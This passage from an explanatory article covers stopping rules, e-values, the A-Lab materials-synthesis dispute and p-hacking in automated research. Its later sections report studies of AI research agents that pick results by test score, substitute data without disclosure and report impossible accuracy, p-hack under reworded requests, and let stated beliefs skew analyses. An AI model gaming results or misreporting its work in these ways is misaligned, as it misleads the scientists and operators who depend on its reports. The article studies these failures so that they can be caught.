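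But if all 1,000 curves are smooth, none will include the catalyst's narrow window between 108 and 114 °C, and the robot will stop with unjustified confidence. *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that one earlier rule can stop while the regret is still large, and derives a new rule from theoretical limits on regret. Those limits still depend on assumptions about the shape of the yield curve.

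### Stopping a search is different from stopping a test

A search that ends too early may miss a better recipe, but it does not bias a later test that uses only new data. The temperature robot can stop at its first reading of 83% if it then makes eight new runs of the winning recipe and eight of the standard one, and counts all 16 results. Bias arises when the robot uses the search data as the test.

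In *Evidence-Gated Research*, Guo (2026) simulated searches for better models in which every candidate looked good during development but failed to meet the full standard for adoption. When Guo fixed the candidate before collecting the test data, it wrongly passed in 0.05% of 100,000 trials. When Guo used the same test data to pick the best of 64 variants and to evaluate it, the rate rose to 3.8%. Testing the chosen variant on fresh data brought the rate back down to 0.06%.

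### Planning the looks in advance

When the test itself is expensive, the laboratory may want to stop it early if the answer is clear. A group-sequential design fixes in advance how many times the laboratory will analyze the data, and when, and sets a stricter significance threshold for each analysis so that the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. McPherson calculated that ten analyses require a threshold of 1.07% each.

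The O'Brien-Fleming method, named after two statisticians, makes early stopping hard and leaves the final test almost unchanged. At each look, the standardised effect (the estimate divided by its standard error) must exceed

c ÷ √(share of the planned data collected so far)

where the constant c depends on the number of looks. For two looks c is about 1.98, so the threshold is 2.80 halfway through and 1.98 at the end. These correspond to p-values of about 0.005 and 0.048.

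Analysing the data several times during a trial can require only a slightly larger sample. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* describes a trial of when to start kidney dialysis in intensive care, with analyses after 90, 180 and 270 deaths. The significance thresholds were 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%, and the three analyses raised the required number of patients from 546 to 560.

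A group-sequential design controls the false-positive rate only for the interim analyses specified in the plan. If the robot checks the results after every run, or the chemist extends the campaign because the result is "almost significant", the laboratory needs another method.

### Betting against the hypothesis of no effect

An e-value is a measure of evidence that cannot be negative and that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. We can think of it as the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the additive does nothing, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. The larger the e-value, the stronger the evidence against the claim.

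If the additive is useless, the run with it should win half of the pairs. Suppose the gambler bets half of the current money on the additive before each pair. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5, so with a useless additive the average multiplier is 1. Here is one possible sequence:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
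| Result | Win | Win | Loss | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win |
| Money ($) | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 | 28.83 |

The robot reports an effect when the money reaches $20, which happens here at the 11th pair. $20 is enough because at most 5% of gamblers who start with $1 in a fair game ever reach it. Suppose each gambler stops on reaching $20. The gamblers' average final money cannot exceed the $1 stake, but if more than 5% of them reached $20, the money held by those winners alone would push the average above $1.

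The general result is Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents as the basis of such tests:

probability that the money ever reaches 1/α, if there is no effect ≤ α

Because the word "ever" covers every possible stopping point, the robot may check the results after every pair, stop at any time or extend the campaign. It may also change the size of its bets based on earlier results, as long as it places each bet before seeing the next result.

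This freedom makes real effects harder to detect. A test planned for exactly 11 pairs would have needed only nine wins, while the gambler needed ten. In Patra and Jha's simulations, e-values kept false positives near 2% over 100 looks. But they detected a small real effect in at most 21% of studies by the time each group had 200 members, compared with 52% for an ordinary test planned at that size. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a laboratory can use a threshold below 1/α if it commits to a maximum number of observations, which suits a campaign with a fixed supply of materials.

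### POPPER: an agent that tests hypotheses with e-values

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built e-values into an agent system called POPPER. Given a hypothesis such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", one language-model agent proposes a measurable consequence to test. Another model checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent writes the code, analyses existing data and returns a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula

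e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

and multiplies the e-values together. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 ÷ √p, which averages exactly 1 when there is no effect. POPPER accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, or 10 for the 10% false-positive rate in these experiments.

In the ZAP70 example, the first test gave a p-value of 1, which reduced the product to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third failed to produce a p-value, and the fourth gave 0.00047. The published final product, 30.78, is correct only if the third test also halved the product, which is a cautious way to count a failed test.

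POPPER's guarantee holds under three conditions. First, if the main hypothesis is false, the effects tested as its consequences must all be absent. Second, the agent must choose each test without seeing the data that test will use, so POPPER's design agent sees only descriptions of the tables. Third, the decision to stop can depend only on the results so far.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives on data whose columns they had shuffled to remove real relationships. DiscoveryBench covers six fields, and the other two sets of hypotheses concern genes that affect immune proteins:

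| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13% | 34% | 30% |
| Combining p-values by Fisher's older method | 31% | 26% | 17% |

POPPER detected 64%, 58% and 59% of the true hypotheses in the three sets. Nine human experts did about as well on the interleukin-2 hypotheses but took almost ten times as long. With a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER's false-positive rate on those hypotheses was 78%. E-values do not protect against an agent that supplies invalid p-values or tests something irrelevant. When the researchers analyzed the failures, misread p-values were the most common cause, at 36%.

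Shuffled data show whether POPPER finds effects in noise, but not whether it misinterprets a real association. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* describes how an agent could take a genetic association in one type of blood cell as evidence of regulation that does not exist. It also notes that POPPER has worked only with static databases. A self-driving laboratory could collect new data for each test, which would make the second condition easier to meet.

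### When the system tests many hypotheses

An e-value threshold of 20 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% for one hypothesis, but a closed-loop system may test hundreds. When Guo applied a valid sequential test to 500 useless candidates in a row without further correction, the chance of adopting at least one was 99.9%.

Guo's remedy divides the permitted error among the candidates. The threshold for each is

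1 ÷ (α × γ × (1 + number of adoptions so far))

where γ is that candidate's share, and the shares add up to at most 1. With equal shares for 500 candidates and α = 0.05, the gambler needs $10,000 for the first adoption and $5,000 for the second. This limits the expected proportion of adoptions that are false. In 5,000 simulated searches with 20 candidates each, Guo's two versions made no false adoptions, but they found only 20% and 25% of the real improvements.

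Other recent systems adapt POPPER's idea. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values to limit the share of false findings when an AI system looks for many kinds of faulty behaviour in another model. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) still tries to refute each hypothesis but replaces the statistical test with a count of contradictions, which is simpler but doesn't provide POPPER's limit on false positives.

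### Continuing after disappointment and giving up too soon

A chemist may plan one test and add more runs only if the result is disappointing. This is optional stopping with two looks at the data, though it can feel like diligence. If the second batch is as large as the first and both tests use the 5% threshold, the false-positive rate is about 8%.

With e-values, the chemist may continue after a disappointing result but must carry the gambler's losses forward. Starting again with a new $1 after each failure would increase the overall chance of a false positive, which could reach 40% with ten fresh starts.

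An agent can also abandon a correct hypothesis too quickly. *EvoBelief (2026)* describes an agent system that had to discover which nutrients made simulated plants grow. The system dropped a correct rule after a plant failed to grow, although growth also required a seed, and the system could not see whether one was present. Noise can have the same effect. If an additive wins 80% of pairs, an agent that gives up at the first loss has a 67% chance of abandoning it within five pairs.

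Even when interim analyses are planned in advance, a poorly chosen rule for giving up can cause a campaign to miss real effects. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that stopping early for lack of an effect, without statistical adjustment, kept false positives below 5% but made the test much less likely to detect a real effect.

The chemist can also use the betting method to test for failure. A second gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the additive wins at least 80% of pairs. Each loss for the additive multiplies this gambler's money by 2.5 and each win multiplies it by 0.625, which is fair if the additive wins exactly 80%. One loss brings the total to $2.50, and four in a row bring it to $39. The robot can stop when either gambler reaches $20. If neither does before the materials run out, the chemist should report the result as undecided.

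## Checking the automated reading of measurements: the A-Lab case

A rule such as "stop when the target is reached" works only if software reads the results correctly. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, software analyzed each powder to identify the substances in it, and the laboratory stopped trying to make a compound once the analysis showed it as more than half of a sample. But the software was given the identity of the target compound, and if it misidentified another substance as the target, the search would end in a false success.

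### How a misreading can steer a campaign

Suppose the temperature robot's software counts any peak in roughly the right place as product. Above 100 °C, a by-product with a peak in the same place also forms. At 110 °C, 65% of the starting material becomes product and 25% becomes by-product, so the software reports a yield of 90%. The true optimum is 85 °C, where the yield is 80%. The optimizer therefore moves towards 110 °C, and each new run there seems to confirm the choice.

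More runs can't correct this error, because the same software reads them all. Repeating the winning experiment corrects the winner's curse, but here it would give 90% again. Random check runs would also match the surrogate model's predictions, because the model has learned to predict the software's readings rather than the true yields.

Researchers often have to tell the software what to look for, because it can recognise a substance only from a description, and no measurements exist for a substance that has never been made. The software may misidentify a sample when it has no good description of what the sample actually contains, or when two substances look the same to the instrument.

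### How the A-Lab chose and made its targets

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The team picked its targets from the Materials Project, a database of known and computed crystals. It kept compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, or nearly so, and that had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard collection of known structures. It also removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from over 24,000 publications. The team expected 146 of the remaining 432 candidates to survive in air, and chose those with readily available ingredients.

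For each target, a model trained on published recipes used similar known materials to propose up to five sets of starting powders. Another model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product. If no recipe produced enough of the target, an active-learning algorithm identified the intermediate compounds that had formed and proposed ingredients that would avoid intermediates with too little energy left to turn into the target. The laboratory tried 353 recipes in all, about six per target.

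### How software identified the products

The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. X-rays scatter off the layers of atoms in a crystal and reinforce each other only at angles that satisfy

wavelength = 2 × distance between layers × sin θ

X-ray diffraction produces a pattern of peaks that depends on the arrangement of the atoms. A powder may contain several crystalline substances, called phases, whose peaks overlap.

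The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so the team simulated them from the computed structures. For each target, they trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. They then ran 100 variants of the network on each measured pattern, accepted the most frequent answer, and used the share of variants that gave it as the confidence. This share measures how consistent the network is but not how likely it is to be right, because all 100 variants can agree on the same wrong answer if the true product is missing from the compounds they were trained on.

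A second program checked the network's answer by Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern that the proposed phases should produce, then adjusts details such as the size of the crystals' repeating unit until the calculated pattern is close to the measured one. A standard measure of the remaining misfit is

R = √[Σ w × (measured − calculated)² ÷ Σ w × measured²]

where the sums run over all measured angles and w gives more weight to more precise readings.

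Szymanski and colleagues trained this program by rewarding it for reducing the misfit in few steps. According to the paper's supplement, they used eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and tested the program on three mixtures of two other compounds. A low misfit shows that the proposed phases can match the pattern, but other phases might match it better. The refinement also started from the phases the network had named, so it was not an independent check.

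### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave of University College London soon questioned the results on the social network X. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then led a full re-examination, which Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, published the following March. They covered 43 compounds, the 41 from the robots and two that the team had made with human help. By their count, the A-Lab team had classed 36 of these as full successes and seven as partial ones, in which the target made up less than half of the sample. They found the following problems among the full successes:

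| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order | 24 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

Some compounds had several of these problems, and only one had none.

The most common problem comes from how the Materials Project represents crystals. Its calculations assign each atom to a definite position, but in many real crystals two metals are scattered at random over the same positions, which chemists call disorder. A calculation can therefore predict a "new" ordered compound when the disordered version has been known for decades.

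Diffraction can sometimes distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one. The ordered version of Mg₃NiO₄, a magnesium nickel oxide, should produce a peak near 21.1°. The measured pattern lacks this peak, and Leeman and colleagues concluded that the sample was an ordinary mixed oxide. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal the ordering lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°, so they could not have refuted the prediction that the compound was ordered.

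Diffraction is of little help in other cases, such as a target containing lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony are neighbours in the periodic table and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions have nearly identical patterns. The repeating unit of the A-Lab's ordered structure was only 0.5% longer than that of the known disordered compound, which is less than the typical error of about 0.6% in the team's computed lengths (converted from their reported error in volume).

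Leeman and colleagues accepted that the laboratory had made three of its targets, or 5% of the original 58, but found earlier reports of all three. They concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They linked the errors to positive testing, citing Klayman and Ha, and argued that nobody should claim a new material without checking whether known ones could explain the same pattern.

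Their own analysis also had weaknesses. They reconstructed the diffraction data from published graphs and did not claim that their fits were definitive. For many compounds, they listed possible known matches without doing a full refinement. When a known and a new phase fitted equally well, they preferred the known one, which is a sensible prior but does not prove that the new phase was absent.

### The authors' replies and the correction

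Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he provided additional data and argued that they confirmed the syntheses. Leeman and colleagues report that his group conceded that the A-Lab did not meet human standards, but maintained that the lab could quickly prove that a substance can be made. The group also said that the materials were "new to the A-Lab".

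*Author Correction*, published in Nature on 19 January 2026, reports that Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues manually re-analysed the diffraction patterns and upheld 36 of 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive because diffraction alone could not establish that the target was present. The researchers also removed a 41st compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. Reviewers assessed the re-analysis after the original paper was published.

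The authors also explained that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now ends in "inorganic materials". The corrected paper counts 36 of 57 targets as made, a success rate of 63%, with four inconclusive and 17 not made.

The 36 upheld compounds are not the same set as the 36 full successes that the critics examined. For example, the critics' set includes the two compounds made with human help, which the correction's count leaves out.

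### Why both sides can be partly right

The correction and the criticism partly address different questions. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the sample contains a disordered version with the same overall composition and crystal structure. The critics asked whether the laboratory had made the ordered compound that the database predicted. They can therefore consider a sample of a known disordered oxide an error even though the corrected paper counts it as a success.

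The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for 38 of the 42 compounds that the A-Lab or its staff made or that remained inconclusive, but for only 6 of the 15 that the team failed to make. We would expect this pattern if the laboratory mostly succeeded with materials that chemists already knew how to make. The pattern also makes the 63% success rate a poor guide to how often the laboratory could make a compound without any known relatives.

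The team searched for known compositions in its original screening but missed those earlier reports. One reason may be that chemists often describe disordered materials as a series with variable proportions. The earlier report of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, covers a range of mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. A search for one exact formula can miss such an entry, so the novelty check is another automated reading that can fail.

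### Did the A-Lab show confirmation bias?

The A-Lab's procedure could easily produce false successes. If its software wrongly reported the target in 5% of samples that did not contain it, and these errors were independent, a target that the laboratory never made would still have a 26% chance of counting as a success after six recipes. This is another case of optional stopping, except that each look at the data uses a new sample.

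However, the feedback loop can explain only a few of the reported successes. Thirty of the 36 upheld compounds came from recipes that the literature-trained models proposed at the start. The active-learning algorithm, which used the software's readings to choose new recipes, found the other six. Any bias towards expected outcomes therefore arose mainly in reading the results and much less in choosing the experiments.

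The team also did extra work on some of the failed targets but not on the successes, which could only raise the success rate. They reheated 11 failed targets by hand, at higher temperatures or after regrinding, and obtained two more compounds. This raised the success rate from 63% to 67%, and leaving out three targets with unreliable calculations raised it to 70%. Szymanski and colleagues report these two higher figures separately from the 63%.

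The manual re-analysis is better evidence than the software's original analysis, because the team tested whether other known phases could explain each pattern. In the 36 upheld cases, they found a satisfactory fit only when they included the target. But the analysts knew which compound they were looking for, and they belonged to the team that had made the claim. An analyst who tends to accept 90% of all patterns, whatever the samples contain, would also uphold about 36 of 40. To rule this out, someone would have to include samples without the target and show that the analyst rejects them. The critics also knew which claims they were challenging, so their analysis wasn't blind either.

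The case therefore shows that an automated laboratory can report compounds its data don't establish and that the lab's design favoured such errors, but not how much the expected answer contributed to them. Software that was given no expected answer could also have confused two nearly identical patterns. Separating these explanations would require giving the same software the same patterns with a wrong target and counting how often it reported that target.

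### Similar problems with other automated readings

Disorder has also caused trouble outside the A-Lab. Microsoft's MatterGen model predicted a new compound, TaCr₂O₆, but the sample chemists made was disordered. Juelsholt (2025) described in a seminar, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, how such tools often misidentify known disordered phases as new ordered ones. Latturner, a chemist who commented on the A-Lab dispute for Chemistry World, thinks a knowledgeable person must check the data until AI systems can handle such disorder.

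Other diffraction software has a narrower task. Leeman and colleagues describe programs that match patterns of organic crystals to a list of calculated structures, including one used in a robotic laboratory. They also describe a program that only classifies a crystal's symmetry. They value these projects partly because the researchers clearly state the limits of their methods. A result that gives only the symmetry is a weaker claim, which is easier to check.

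The same risk exists when an instrument measures something indirectly. The GPT-5 protein project estimated the amount of protein from fluorescence. If an ingredient glowed by itself, the software could count its light as protein, and the optimizer would add more of that ingredient. A laboratory can test for this by measuring the ingredient in a mixture that cannot make protein.

Sisson reports that the A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. Such an agent has access to both the result it was seeking and the measurement, so its interpretation needs a check by a person or program given only the measurement.

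### Re-reading a random sample blind

The operator picks runs at random from both the reported successes and failures. An analyst then receives the raw measurements, but not the target, the recipe or the software's result. For diffraction, the analyst needs to know which elements the sample contains, because many compounds have similar patterns. The analyst lists the phases that could explain each pattern, and another person compares the list with the software's result. Ideally the analyst comes from outside the team, since a colleague may guess the target from the elements.

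If 10% of the successes reported by the software are wrong, a blind re-reading of 20 successes has an 88% chance of including at least one error. If an analyst re-reads 30 and finds no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 10%, provided the analyst's readings are reliable. Re-reading failures as well shows whether the software misses compounds that are present. The A-Lab correction gives no such error rate.

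### Testing the software with decoy targets

A decoy target is a compound given to the software as the expected answer even though the sample cannot contain it. The A-Lab trained a separate network for each target, so its team could retrain a network with the decoy in place of the target and run it on stored patterns. This would require computing time but no new experiments.

Suppose the software reports the decoy in 6 of 40 samples. Its estimated false-positive rate is then 15%, although with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 30%. At 15%, we would expect two or three false successes among 17 absent targets, even with only one sample each.

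Decoys should be difficult to reject, because almost any software would look reliable when tested with a compound whose pattern is completely different. A better test would be to make the well-known disordered magnesium nickel oxide on purpose, then have the software check the sample for the ordered Mg₃NiO₄. Unlike decoys, which test only the reading, a null campaign tests the whole loop by using samples that cannot succeed.

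### Comparing rivals and using a second method

The software should first look for the best explanation that uses only known phases, including disordered ones and unreacted ingredients. It should then add the target and see whether the fit improves. A slightly better fit is weak evidence, because the best fit with the target can never be worse than the best fit without it. (The software can always set the amount of target to zero.)

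A stronger test uses peaks that the target would produce and its rivals would not. The operator should list these peaks before the scan and make sure the instrument covers them. If the target and a rival would produce the same pattern, further analysis of the same scan cannot distinguish them.

The laboratory then needs a second method that measures a different property. Neutron diffraction can often distinguish neighbouring elements that X-rays cannot. Chemical analysis gives the proportions of the elements, although in a mixture it may give only the average over several phases. The A-Lab team used chemical analysis on one failed target, a calcium chromium phosphate. The product contained 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of the expected 0.66, which suggested that some of the phosphate had evaporated. The same test would be just as useful for apparent successes.

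### Allowing an inconclusive verdict

If software can only report "made" or "not made", its result is arbitrary when two explanations fit the measurement equally well. The operator should add a third option, "inconclusive", and decide in advance how much better the target must fit than the best alternative to count as made.

An inconclusive sample should go to the second method. Until that result arrives, the system should not count the target as made, and the optimizer should not treat the recipe as a failure. If some cases remain unresolved, the report can give the full range of possible success rates. For the A-Lab, under the corrected paper's definition of success, the rate is 63% if none of the four inconclusive compounds was present and 70% if all four were.

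## Checking the analysis and the choice of what to report

A laboratory can read every measurement correctly and still report a false effect, because the same readings usually allow several reasonable analyses. Someone has to choose the outcome, the comparison and the statistical test, and then decide which results to report. People often make these choices in ways that favour the result they want. Several recent experiments test whether AI agents do the same.

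### How p-hacking works among people

Suppose the chemist tests a useless additive at three temperatures and measures the product's yield and purity, which have a correlation of 0.5. One comparison chosen in advance gives a false positive 5% of the time. Reporting whichever of yield and purity looks better at one temperature raises the rate to 9%. Choosing the best of the three temperatures for one outcome raises it to 14%, and choosing the best of all six comparisons raises it to 25%.

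Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn drew wide attention to this problem in 2011 with *False-Positive Psychology*, which showed that undisclosed choices in analysis and reporting inflate the false-positive rate. They called these choices "researcher degrees of freedom".

The chemist can have this problem after running only one test. Suppose the chemist plots all six comparisons, notices that purity at 90 °C looks most promising, and tests only that. If the result is significant, the chemist can honestly report having run one test, but the false-positive rate is still 25%, because with different data the chemist would have tested a different comparison. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths".

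Nagy et al. (2025) catalogue 40 questionable research practices in quantitative research, leaving out fraud and honest mistakes, and conclude that such practices are pervasive.

It is harder to establish how much damage they do. In one large project, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) examined the results of 42 teams with a known view on immigration. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increases support, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. Miao and colleagues also used AI agents to map the range of defensible analyses. They found that 40% of the statistically significant human results were among the most extreme 5% of that range, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. This is consistent with selective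 reporting.

Other evidence suggests more modest damage. The average gap between the two political camps was only 0.6 standard errors. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, describe an earlier project in which 164 teams studied the same financial data. The middle half of the teams' estimates spanned about one standard error of a single estimate. If the teams' choices did not depend on the results, this variation would increase total uncertainty by only about a quarter. Such projects may also exaggerate the usual problem, because they often use complex observational data that require more decisions than a simple experiment.

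The harm also depends on the prior. In the earlier example, where one additive in ten works, p-hacking that raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 25% cuts the share of positive results that are true from 64% to 26%. If half of all additives work, the share falls only from 94% to 76%. P-hacking therefore does more harm in a laboratory searching for rare successes than in one testing well-supported ideas.

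### Choosing the study with the best test score

Some AI systems carry out machine-learning projects from the idea to the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which results to report.

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a model to the training data, compare versions on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version performs. If they also use the test score to choose the version, that score is no longer a fair measure.

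Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it before. A program had to decide whether sequences of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule. From each of 20 projects, they took five candidate studies that ranked in the same order by training, validation and test score. They then made a second version of each set with the order of the test scores reversed. Each system used its own selection step to choose from each version ten times per project, giving 200 trials per condition.

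| Study chosen, ranked by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, inverted test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Middle three | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18% | 19.5% |
| Worst | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

The researchers changed only the test scores, so both systems must have used them. However, the inverted sets are artificial. A sensible scientist who saw excellent training scores and terrible test scores would suspect that the model had memorised its training data, and might prefer another. The error is to choose a study by its test score and then report that score as independent evidence.

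This is the winner's curse again, and the size of the error depends on the noise. The test set had 10,000 examples, so at an accuracy of 80%, chance moves a score by about 0.4 percentage points. Picking the best of five equally good studies would overstate its accuracy by only about half a point. In a laboratory where each reading has a noise of five points, picking the best of five equally good recipes would overstate the yield by almost six points. The same selection step would do more harm in the laboratory unless the chosen recipe were tested again in fresh runs.

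The simplest remedy is to hide the final test results from the part of the system that makes the choice. In a laboratory, the agent can use the search data to choose a recipe, and a separate program can then order the confirming runs and report all of their results.

### What Luo and colleagues did not find

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems peeked at the test data. They randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a system that had learned the true rule would score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score could indicate that the system had used the test labels. Neither system peeked in any of its 20 runs.

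However, both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had generated themselves. The AI Scientist v2 did so in five runs, and in three of them it reported an accuracy of 100%. The finished papers did not always disclose the change. According to its logs, Agent Laboratory made one substitution to speed up training or prototyping, so a system can produce an impossible result by taking a shortcut, without attempting to cheat.

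The researchers also offered each system two equally valid measures of accuracy and arranged the errors so that one would look worse. They did not find that either system deliberately chose the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on the order in which the measures were listed. With one measure listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the other looked better. With the order reversed, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but sometimes substituted measures of its own.

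Their remaining test asked the systems to choose four datasets from a list of 20 at five levels of difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score for each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list about 80% of the time, whatever their difficulty. A laboratory agent that selects its own targets could similarly raise its success rate by choosing materials that earlier results suggest are easy to make.

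These were only two systems, running on models from 2025 or earlier. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gives a newer example of a misleading score. Two coding agents, one using Claude Opus 4.8 and the other GPT-5.5, wrote programs for a task on Quran recitation data. Each agent had three attempts of up to 30 experiments or one hour. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.0071 and Claude 0.0783, where lower is better. But GPT-5.5's programs contained 19 to 41 constants that looked like memorised answers, while Claude's contained none. Some of those constants may be legitimate, but the count is still a reason to test the winning program on new data before calling it better.

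### Asking an agent for a significant result

The wording of an operator's request can also encourage p-hacking. In a February 2026 experiment by Asher and colleagues, two coding agents analysed four published political-science datasets that showed little or no effect. Across 640 sessions, the researchers varied how they framed the research and how strongly they pushed for significance. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary prompts and refused open requests for significant results, which they described as scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented the same search as a way to bound the uncertainty, the agents tried many statistical models to find larger effects.

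Reporting the range of results from many reasonable models is good practice, so the reworded request had a legitimate meaning. But an agent that reports one end of the range as the answer is p-hacking. The estimates also rose more in studies that allowed more analytical choices. An operator who sees an agent refuse to p-hack therefore has little assurance about how it will respond to a request that sounds more respectable.

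Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich found in *Inference After Coding Agents* (November 2026) that newer agents could produce false positives without being asked to p-hack. They simulated a randomised trial of a job-support programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to explore. Four agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of the datasets, with rates of 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

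The trial measured nine outcomes at two dates. If those 18 measures were independent, at least one would be significant at the 5% level in 60% of datasets. Outcomes such as employment and earnings tend to move together, which would lower that figure. The highest rates therefore suggest that some agents searched further, for example among subgroups or different statistical models. The instructions also left those choices open.

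The prompt behind these figures asked for a finding and offered no easy way to report that there was none, so the figures do not measure how often agents give false answers to a precise question. But chemists may well ask a laboratory agent for the most interesting result of a campaign, and many readers would accept the p-value it returns without question. A better request specifies the outcome and comparison and states that "no effect" is an acceptable answer.

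Agents' attempts to restrain themselves did not solve the problem. Some corrected their p-values for the number of tests, but chose which tests to count after looking at the data. On real immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran it on random parts of the data, it was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its original analysis if that analysis was significant as when it was not. On data from a well-known minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the same choice every time, while GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to repeat its choice when the result looked favourable. An operator therefore can't infer an agent's behaviour from another agent's behaviour or from its statements about its own caution.

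### When the agent starts with a belief

Miao and colleagues tested whether a stated belief alone can change an agent's analysis. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents data on four disputed questions, including the one about immigration and social policy. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph expressing one view and 20 received one expressing the opposing view. All were also told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses, could use earlier results to decide what to try next, and then reported one of the 100.

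In the first round, agents with opposing views got almost the same average results. The gap between them grew over the ten rounds and widened again when the agents selected an analysis to report. On immigration, the final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. When the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes, the gap was still about 40% as large as on the real data. Since the shuffled data contained no effect, the agents' choices must have produced that gap.

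The agents' notes suggest how this happened. Two agents with opposing views found nearly the same negative relationship between immigration and support for social policy. The agent with the anti-immigration view treated it as a consistent finding. The other suspected that differences between countries had caused it and decided to control for them. The suspicion was reasonable, but an agent that raises such doubts only about unwelcome results will end up favouring its own view.

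An expert would have trouble detecting result selection from a finished report. Miao and colleagues gave reviewers a summary of each reported analysis and asked whether it had a major methodological error. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 analyses, and most human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers could not see the 99 alternatives that the agent had left out.

Other evidence suggests that a stated belief does not always have this effect. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues used the same immigration question in *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, also released as *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026). They told Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, to take the role of a researcher who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The number of runs that supported this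 hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Both changes could easily be due to chance. Gunsilius and colleagues also report that the latest models appear to resist persona prompts.

The newer models may be more robust, but the tasks also differed. Miao's agents had to run 100 analyses and pick one, while Alizadeh's agents could report all their estimates. Fixing in advance which quantity to estimate did not remove the gap in Miao's experiment, so an agent that must pick a single analysis still has room to favour a belief.

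A laboratory agent's own notes could bias its later analyses. If GPT-5 writes in its notebook that spermidine stabilises the cell's protein-making machinery, and a later analysis begins with that note, the note could have the same effect as Miao's opening paragraph. None of these experiments tested this. An operator could test it by giving the same results to several new agents, some with the notebook, some without it and some with a version that states the opposite hypothesis. If the agents' conclusions match whichever hypothesis their notebook states, the data alone do not establish the result.

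### The same estimates can lead to different verdicts

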